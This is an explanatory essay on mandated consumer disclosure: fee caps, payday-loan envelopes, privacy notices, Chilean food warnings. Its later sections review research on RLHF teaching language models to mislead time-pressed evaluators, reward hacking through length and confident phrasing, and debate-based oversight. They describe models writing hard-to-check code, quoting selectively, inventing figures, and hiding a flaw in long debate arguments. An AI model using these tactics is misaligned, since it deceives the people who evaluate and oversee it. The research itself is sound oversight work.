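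A standard form can also spread a mistake. Since 2018, European buyers of structured products have received a document of at most three pages, with a risk score from one to seven and estimates of future returns. The original method based these estimates on the previous five years, so after a long rise in share prices even the "unfavourable" scenario could show a healthy profit. Sellers could therefore comply with the law and still mislead buyers, until regulators changed the method.

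### All-in prices

Sellers can state the full price of a ticket or hotel room, but StubHub's experiment showed why they may prefer not to. Since May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has required American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include all mandatory fees in any price they advertise, and to display the total more prominently than almost any other price information. The FTC had originally proposed a rule for nearly every industry. Some states go further than the final rule, including California, whose law on mandatory fees took effect in July 2024.

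Britain's equivalent took effect in April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and applies to consumer sales generally. The advertised price must include taxes, which the American rule lets sellers add later. Chetty and colleagues' supermarket experiment suggests that including them matters. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The authority opened its first cases in November 2025, including one into StubHub's fees.

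### Telling borrowers the cost or limiting the fee

The CARD Act, a 2009 American law on credit cards, allows a direct comparison between disclosing a cost and limiting it. From February 2010, issuers could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, the law limited most late fees to $25, or $35 for a customer who had already paid late recently.

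The law also required issuers to show on monthly statements how long the debt would last if the customer made only minimum payments, what that would cost, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. For example, somebody who owes $3,000 at 16.5 percent and pays $60 a month will take 83 months to clear the debt and pay about $1,980 in interest. Paying $105 a month clears it in 36 months and costs about $770 in interest.

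Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover but which had followed similar trends before it took effect.

| Measure | Effect on consumer cards | Estimated saving across the US |
|---|---|---|
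| Limits on fees | Borrowing costs fell by 1.6% of balances a year | $11.9 billion a year |
| 36-month payment on statements | Accounts paying about that amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3% | At most $57 million a year |

The fee limits saved borrowers at least 200 times as much as the new disclosure did. Riskier borrowers benefited most, with those whose credit scores were below 660 saving 5.3 percent of their balances. Many customers may never have seen the disclosure, because people who banked online usually had to open a PDF of their statement to find it. A better-placed warning might have saved more, but the gap is very large.

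Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether banks had raised interest rates to recover the lost fees. Their best estimate was that banks hadn't, although they could rule out only an offset of more than 61 percent of the lost fees. They point out that limiting one fee can lower the total cost only if the market is not perfectly competitive and customers overlook part of the fee. Otherwise, sellers would raise another price to make up for the lost fee.

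Disclosure can have a larger effect when it reaches people at the right moment. At a national payday lending chain, Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse printed information on the envelopes in which borrowers received their cash. Payday loans last about two weeks, and many borrowers renew them. At a typical fee of $15 per $100, a $300 loan costs $45 for two weeks but $270 if the borrower renews it for three months.

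Showing payday borrowers how the dollar fees add up reduced the take-up of new loans by 11 percent over the next four months, according to the registry entry for this experiment, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2017). *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, from the research network J-PAL, reports that the dollar fees also reduced the amount borrowed per pay cycle by $55 (23 percent), compared with $38 for a comparison of APRs and $28 for information about how long borrowers typically take to repay. The dollar figures may have worked best because borrowers didn't have to convert anything.

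Most borrowers kept borrowing, and Bertrand and Morse take no position on whether better disclosure is enough. *Disclosure 2.5*, a 2013 post on the law blog Credit Slips, adds that the lenders didn't change their behaviour during the experiment. If a law required these envelopes, lenders could respond, for example by having staff distract customers with conversation while handing over the money.

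### Privacy notices that nobody needs to read

Privacy notices provide the strongest evidence against simplification. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) surveyed people about risky sexual behaviour and varied the privacy notice they saw first. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, everybody was told that the survey would help to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. The six versions of the notice contained the same policy, but one followed every recommended practice, including clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and another followed none. A control group saw a blank screen.

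The privacy policy was bad for participants because it allowed the researchers to sell their data and give it to insurers, and didn't promise to keep it secure. Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed. People who were shown the policy were happy with it, and so were those who saw a blank screen instead.

In a related experiment, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 people either vague or explicit excerpts from Facebook's and Google's policies. The respondents seemed to have read closely, but the wording made no difference to their view of what they had agreed to. Many thought they had accepted practices they found intrusive, even when the excerpts described those practices only vaguely.

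In *Cognitive Economic Curves* (2025), Bucher, Caplin and colleagues asked 300 paid participants to accept or reject privacy policies for imaginary apps. On each trial, the screen listed five "red flag" practices to avoid. Accepting a policy with two or fewer of them raised the participant's chance of winning an $8 prize, and accepting one with more lowered it. The researchers added ten irrelevant clauses to some policies and wrote some in long, legalistic sentences.

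Both changes led to more mistakes, and the irrelevant clauses did more damage than the long sentences. Irrelevant clauses made people reject more good policies, while long sentences made them accept more bad ones. At least in this experiment, a seller with bad terms would have gained more from long sentences than from irrelevant clauses.

Participants here knew what to look for, had money at stake and had to scroll to the end of each policy. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had none of these reasons to pay attention. Clear writing seems to help people who are already looking for something, but it doesn't make other people start looking.

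Bucher and colleagues' results also show a weakness in laws that require a minimum readability score, such as New York's and Florida's rules for insurance policies. That score, like the Fog index, depends only on word and sentence length, so an insurer could add ten irrelevant clauses without lowering it.

### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar, who ran the survey with the blank screen, had long argued that disclosure laws don't work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) made this case in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and again in their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. Bubb (2015) sets out the argument in *TMI?*, a review of the book.

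Disclosure laws assume that people want to make careful decisions for themselves. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most people avoid decisions when they can and use little information when they can't. They cite a study in which half the patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment, and another in which employees typically spent less than an hour deciding how to invest their retirement savings. Even Richard Posner, a prominent federal judge, admitted signing his home loan documents without reading them.

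Disclosures also compete with each other for readers' attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider counted 49 at a typical mortgage closing, so merging two would still leave 48. Each new disclosure law seems harmless by itself, and lawmakers rarely repeal old ones.

They object that a simpler form doesn't make a complicated choice simple. The APR is probably the best-known simple score in consumer credit, but it doesn't show a borrower whether a lower monthly payment is worth more interest in the long run, or whether a cheaper loan is worth the risk of a penalty for early repayment. They conclude that lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure. In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) advised members worried about the collection of personal data to look for other solutions.

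Bubb accepts much of this as a criticism of long documents that try to teach people everything, but he rejects a general presumption against disclosure and would test each disclosure separately. He also points out that some disclosures aim to influence people rather than instruct them, so it doesn't matter much if readers never study the subject. The payday envelopes partly have this aim.

Whether disclosure is the better policy also depends on the alternative. For credit cards, a fee limit worked much better than a statement disclosure, but the regulator has to know which fees are too high. Ofgem's limit on energy tariffs shows that restricting products can also have drawbacks. A total price on a concert ticket takes buyers almost no time to read, and they can still buy whatever they like.

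### Warnings on Chilean food

A label can also work by changing the product, even if few buyers read it. Since June 2016, Chile has required packaged foods high in sugar, calories, saturated fat or salt to carry a separate black octagon for each. Shoppers don't have to compare grams or read a table. The same law banned advertising these foods to children and selling them in schools.

Lindsey Smith Taillie, Marcela Reyes and colleagues (2020) followed the drink purchases of 2,383 households in *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising on sugar-sweetened beverage purchases from 2015 to 2017*. Purchases of drinks that needed a warning were 23.7 percent lower than expected from the trend before the law. The study had no comparison group outside Chile, and it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the restrictions on advertising and in schools.

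Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero (2023) studied labels more directly in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, by comparing products with and without warnings. Shoppers switched to products without warnings, mostly from foods they had wrongly believed were healthy. A warning on a breakfast cereal, for example, may surprise people more than one on a chocolate bar. Manufacturers also changed their recipes, and many products ended up just below the limits. The researchers estimate that the labels gave consumers a benefit worth 1.8 percent of their spending on these products, and that the recipe changes increased it.

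### What moves outside the label

The same limits show how sellers respond to what a label measures. Since 2019, a solid food with added sugar has needed the sugar warning if it contains more than 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams. A manufacturer that cuts the sugar from 10.5 to 9.9 grams avoids the warning, while one that cuts it from 30 to 20 grams must still carry it. Sweeteners don't count towards the limit, and Camila Zancheta Ricardo and colleagues (2021) found that the share of Chilean products containing them rose from about 38 to 44 percent after the law. Mexico, which adopted similar octagons in 2020, requires a separate warning about children consuming sweeteners.

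Every short disclosure leaves something out, and that is where a seller has most freedom.

| Disclosure | What it makes prominent | What can stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| American credit-card box | Interest rates and main fees | Fees for lost cards and copies of statements |
| Mutual fund summary | Annual fees and past returns | The fund's own trading costs |
| Chilean octagons | Sugar, calories, saturated fat, salt | Sweeteners and other additives |
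| American all-in price | Total with mandatory fees | Taxes, shipping and optional extras |
| British all-in price | Total with taxes and mandatory fees | Optional extras |

Under all-in price rules, a hotel that charges $80 for a room and a $20 resort fee must now advertise $100. It could instead drop the fee and charge $25 for parking. If 80 percent of guests park, the hotel still earns an average of $20 per guest, and it can legally advertise $80 because parking is optional. The rules stop sellers from leaving unavoidable fees out of advertised prices, but they don't cover the avoidable extras that Gabaix and Laibson studied.

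Credit cards may have gone through a similar shift. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the average late fee had risen from less than $13 in 1995 to about $34 in 2005. Issuers could still print late fees outside the box during those years. But in 1996 the Supreme Court also allowed national banks to charge customers in other states whatever late fees the bank's home state permitted, so the placement of late fees can't explain the whole increase.

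### Who chooses the few facts

The choice of what to include in a short disclosure is partly political. Congress chose the first contents of the credit-card box, and regulators later moved late fees into it and the method of calculating balances out of it. Chile's government chose the four nutrients for its food labels and set their limits. When the FTC narrowed its fee rule to two industries, it also chose which customers would see a total price. Even an automated summary that a buyer requests leaves out whatever the software ranks as minor.

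In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Schwartz and Ian Ayres propose requiring companies to survey their customers regularly about what they think their contracts say. A company could enforce a term at least as good as the typical customer expects, even if it was on page eleven. It could enforce a worse term only if it printed it in a warning box with a standard government border. The Chilean cereal results support this approach, since labels changed choices most where shoppers had been wrong. The rule would have helped the tenant only if most tenants didn't expect a lease to renew itself for a year.

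Bucher and colleagues describe a different approach, the Consumer Duty of Britain's financial regulator, which makes firms responsible for whether customers understand what they receive. Firms must test important communications on customers where appropriate, and those that already test messages to increase sales should test for understanding to an equivalent standard. The insurer with the renewal letters would have to test whether customers understood the price increase. Firms design these tests themselves, though, so an insurer could still ask easy questions.

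## Language models trained on the approval of hurried evaluators

Developers of language models also test messages on people and keep what works. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. Evaluators often have only a few minutes per answer. If a mistake takes longer than that to find, the answer can score as well as a correct one.

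Suppose a model gets 40 percent of its answers right. Another 40 percent contain a mistake that evaluators usually spot, and the other 20 percent contain one that they usually miss. Evaluators approve 90 percent of the correct answers, 20 percent of those with an obvious mistake and 80 percent of those with a hidden one. In each round of training, the developer keeps the approved answers and teaches the model to produce the three kinds in the proportions found among them.

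| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious mistake | Hidden mistake | Wrong answers that evaluators approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 3% | 27% | 73% |

The training reduces the share of wrong answers from 60 to 31 percent. But evaluators miss most of the remaining mistakes, so the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct) rises from 40 to 73 percent. On questions that the model can never answer correctly, training only makes evaluators more likely to accept its mistakes. If two-thirds of those mistakes are obvious at first, two rounds of training raise approval from 40 to 73 percent.

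As with the insurer's renewal letters, nobody in this example sets out to hide anything. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for this kind of selection. They applied it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, but it works for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share *p* of answers has the trait before training, training changes that share by

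*p*(1 − *p*)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average weight that training gives to answers with the trait, m₀ is the average weight for answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In their model, the weight rises exponentially with the reward. In the example it is simply the approval rate, so the share of hidden mistakes changes in the first round by 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.55)/0.60, or 6.7 percentage points. The trait spreads whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model never makes hidden mistakes to begin with, *p* is zero and training can't spread them.

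### Three minutes for a question, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is whether the answer is correct. Experts with unlimited time can establish this, but that is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is what one evaluator decides in limited time. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward. RLHF raises the training reward in the hope that the oracle reward will rise with it.

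In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other task, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from earlier evaluators' judgments of arguments on the same kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost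 as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who could program in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

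| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after RLHF. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent at least as much time checking after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after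 RLHF.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong, so the harm seems to come from the imperfect training reward and not from RLHF itself.

### Stories cut off after 482 tokens

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard version of RLHF, but other researchers have disputed this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the reading experiment and noticed that the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. They found a likely cause in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens during training. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones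 as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

The reward models scored a question, two answers and an argument without access to the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Most of the questions were therefore like the ones in the example that the model can never answer correctly, where training can only make wrong answers more convincing.

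Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can handle longer texts. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 percent, about chance, to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had when they ran the original code.

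They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, nor the version with the task-specific reward, nor the programming experiment. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem because about a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit. Each corrected run on the reading task took about three days on eight expensive processors.

The corrected experiment refutes the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy unchanged in this setting. It had no human evaluators, though, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became harder to spot. Higher accuracy doesn't rule that out, because accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, as they do in the example at the start of this section.

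According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors said that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that evaluators with little time can't check a long text either, that human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the whole story, and that cut-off inputs are common among developers with less computing power than the leading companies. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other aids, and that the original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story.

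The critics are right that this wasn't a typical training setup. The human results still show what can happen when a developer rewards arguments that nobody compares with the source. But the models dated from 2023 and had only seven billion parameters. Current models can read far longer texts, and developers can often use automatic checks to reward mathematics and code. The result is most likely to apply to current systems on tasks that are too hard for the model and take the evaluator too long to check.

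### Unreadable programs, selected quotations and invented figures

Only some of the behaviours that misled evaluators count as truthful concealment. A program is a complete disclosure in one sense, because everything it does follows from its text, just as a year's cost follows from the gym's price list. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces that a reader can check separately) and more complicated branching. In one case, evaluators easily found the mistake in the program written before RLHF, because it was in a single helper function. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier one. But its nested loops were so hard to follow that the evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

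The incentive to win approval doesn't explain why the code became harder to read, though. The training reward for programming depended only on two tests, so writing clearer code didn't raise it. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the 384-token limit on each program may have pushed the model to write denser code.

The model also defended wrong answers with genuine quotations. One question was whether characters called the Belphins were robots or aliens. They were robots, but the model chose aliens and supported its answer by quoting lines about the stars from the story. An evaluator wrote that it had provided the evidence needed. Like Milgrom's salesman, the model showed only the favourable facts, and a reader who checked the quotations would have found them in the story.

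Invented evidence is falsehood, not truthful concealment. In an argument that Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated, the model gave figures for the billions that free access to research papers would add to national economies, and an evaluator agreed with the answer because of them. The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but less convincingly. The reward models weren't given the story, so they couldn't distinguish invented quotations from genuine ones. Giving them the story would probably reduce invented quotation more than selective quotation, because a selected quotation passes a simple check against the source.

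A detector that examines a model's internal calculations for signs of deliberate deception did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them whenever a trigger appeared. One possible explanation is that the concealment came from selection, so there was no intention to detect. Another is that the models had no internal sign that their answers were wrong.

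### Reward models that prefer long answers

Researchers have linked high rewards to length more often than to any other trait. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Prasann Singhal and others, in which a model's answers became longer and worse as it was trained with a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, ranks the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form. It also reports a length bias in reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning. A longer answer isn't necessarily less honest, but a mistake is easier to miss in it, like the flood exclusion in a long insurance policy.

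Careless judgments may add to the bias. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In some rounds, the explanation page presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised details of the response they had rejected.

Wu then trained reward models on preference data after randomly reversing a growing share of the choices. With the original data, the correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16. With half of the choices reversed, which left them with no information about quality, it rose to 0.39. Reward models seem to rely more on length when human judgments are less informative. An ordinary accuracy check might not reveal the problem, since reversing a tenth of the choices lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage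 points. These reward models were small, with at most two billion parameters, and random reversals may not resemble the errors of hurried people.

Newer reward models don't always prefer long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers to school mathematics questions, one correct and one wrong. The wrong answer was about 180 words long, and the correct one was either about 170 words or padded to about 480. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases.

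The oldest of the five reward models, from 2023, did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did worse on those questions, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones and removing it.

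All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." Adding such a phrase to correct answers cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. Training on these rewards would give a language model an incentive to leave out a warning that a hurried reader could use.

Penalizing length directly can create a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with three billion parameters and subtracted points from its reward for every 100 tokens it wrote. Its answers became shorter but also more confident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When they trained it without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty caused the shift.

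Persson warned that a firm forced to disclose a fee clearly might make the product more complicated instead. Similarly, a language model trained to drop one bias can develop another. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training and concluded that none had reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone rather than replaced by another. The usual test scores a fixed set of answers, but a new bias shows up only in the answers that the model writes after further training.

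The early finding that reward models favour length therefore doesn't apply to every current one, but recent open models still have biases in their rewards. Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their commercial products, so outsiders can't check how biased those are.

### Messages with more claims than a reader can check

Dense answers may be harder to judge even if they aren't long. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed the answers of several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how an answer looked and missed well-written mistakes. The scoring method also changed each round, so density may not be the only cause.

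For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models different instructions for persuading people on political issues, counted the factual claims in each conversation and measured participants' attitudes afterwards. Instructions that led models to make more claims tended to make them more persuasive, but the techniques that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate.

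Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of conversations that happened to contain many or few facts, but the instructions may also have changed the tone or structure of the messages. More facts can persuade people for good reasons, so persuasion alone doesn't show that anybody was misled. The fall in accuracy is more worrying because a reader rarely has time to check every claim. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, a message with three claims has an 86 percent chance of being entirely true, compared with 28 percent for a message with 25 claims.

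The team's later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared newer systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, across almost 19,000 conversations. AI was more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

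After coaching, the experts matched an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. This extends the finding about quantity to 2026 models, but it doesn't show that the models' claims were false or that people would have changed their minds back if they had checked them.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

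Software companies face the evaluator's problem every day, because a colleague usually reviews a programmer's change to shared code before it is accepted. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year.

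The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month, and by then its own labels attributed about 90 percent of changes to AI. Since early 2025, the number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of changes that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
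| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approval from a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were reviewing more code than before, but not enough to keep up. At first, 39 of every 100 changes received a written comment and 61 didn't. Later there were 3.1 times as many changes, so for every 100 at first there were now 310, of which about 65 received a comment and 245 didn't.

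Other studies suggest that the strain extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers of open-source AI projects left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on changes with and without signs of AI authorship. That may mean they paid less attention, or that more of the lines were routine. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, suggests that AI review tools don't remove developers' difficulty with the volume of code. Its evidence is correlational, and developers with too much to review may be more likely to use the tools.

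Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-written changes made after the goal was announced drew about 9 percent more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to acceptance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that changes written by four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments than human ones. But the agents' changes were accepted faster on average, possibly because they were narrower in scope.

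The company's usual quality measures barely changed. The share of changes that reviewers accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. The acceptance rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers approve more changes without comment, and none of these measures detects code that becomes hard to maintain.

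People also have to notice that a change was bad before they undo it. With fewer people reading the code closely, a subtle mistake could stay in place longer, and the reversal rate would look good until someone found it. The insurer's renewal figures had the same weakness.

This is the most recent evidence of the pressure on evaluators, since it covers models released as late as February 2026. It comes from an unusually favourable setting, a company that did not limit spending on AI tools. It also doesn't show that any of the code was written to be hard to check, or that the company trained a model on its reviewers' decisions. A developer that did use accepted changes as a training reward would recreate the incentive in the opening example, with reviewers who had even less time per change. Some researchers therefore propose rewarding models for answers that a reader can check.

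## AI debates: arguments too long for the judge to check

A code reviewer with ten minutes can't read a long program closely, but can check a single line if somebody points to it. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) applies this idea to AI training. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The developer rewards the winner, so a system gains nothing from a mistake that its opponent can expose. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors can't check directly.

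*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one AI system that changes code and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the coding system quotes the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

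If an argument has 1,024 steps and the challenger can keep picking the half that contains the mistake, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always knows which half to pick.

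Experiments with real judges have been fairly encouraging. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), three earlier studies found that judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The adviser caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

### A false step that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano screened the judges for careful reasoning and accepted only people who got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for them.

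At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions, or by making true claims that added up to a misleading impression. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each tactic. For example, they let debaters challenge the overall impression as well as the individual claims. To stop debaters from reinterpreting a vague statement later, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. But a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

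Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 1,000-digit number like the one in Arora and colleagues' contract is prime, when it is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove the claim false without finding the factors. The debater argues that if the number weren't prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The debater then divides the range up to the square root into 100 parts, each equally likely to contain such a factor, and claims separately that each part contains none. Of these 100 claims, 99 are true and one is false.

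The honest debater has run the quick test and knows that one claim is false, but not which one. A method that reliably found the false claim would soon lead to the factor itself. Even if the judge could settle one claim with a lot of work, a challenge to a random claim would succeed only 1 percent of the time. If the dishonest debater then split the chosen claim into 100 smaller ones, the chance would fall to 1 in 10,000. A developer who rewarded the winner would therefore be training the system to lie.

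### Why a valid argument looks the same

The honest debater can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a valid argument of 100 steps. In both cases the judge sees one debater vouch for a long argument and another insist that it contains an error but fail to point to it.

Checking a few steps hardly helps, as with the clauses of the long insurance policy. Suppose the judge initially thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be valid or to contain one false step. Finding ten steps correct raises the chance that it is valid to only 53 percent, and the judge has to find 90 correct to reach 91 percent.

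Barnes and Christiano admit that the number example is unusually easy to see through. An honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in a proof about the quick test would be much easier to find than a factor of the number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof. The physics arguments offered no such difference in difficulty. Length wasn't a reliable sign of dishonesty, because an expert's real reasons often rest on experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, and explaining them in simple steps takes a long time. Two honest arguments that the researchers mapped contained about 30 claims each when they were less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

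When asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest physics arguments, the researchers said they hadn't tested this systematically. They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion.

### Writing out every step

One solution is to ban claims that neither debater can check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras require one system to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other system points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because each step is simple, an honest challenger can check them all and find any false one.

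*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 blog post about this work, uses the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which someone has to decide whether each of 500 studies has clear flaws. The first system predicts what a person would decide for all 500, the second disputes one prediction, and a person then judges that one study. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets, and the honest system does little more work than it would take to solve the problem.

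Under these rules, the lie about the 1,000-digit number fails because the liar would have to write out a division for every possible factor. But some true answers fail too. A language model may reach an answer through shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument for that answer that people can follow may be too long for any system to write. If the model's own argument takes 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. Explaining only the disputed step would cut the total to 2,000, but it would also let a dishonest system make claims that neither side can check.

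The post suggests testing whether the first system can solve the kind of problem it makes claims about. In the number example, the challenger could multiply two primes itself and ask a fresh copy of the first system about the result. But for some problems, creating a test question with a known answer is too hard. The system could also reply that it doesn't know, and the researchers had no way to show that this made its original claim suspicious.

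### Probabilities instead of challenges

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, doesn't require the honest side to find the mistake. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and bets that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

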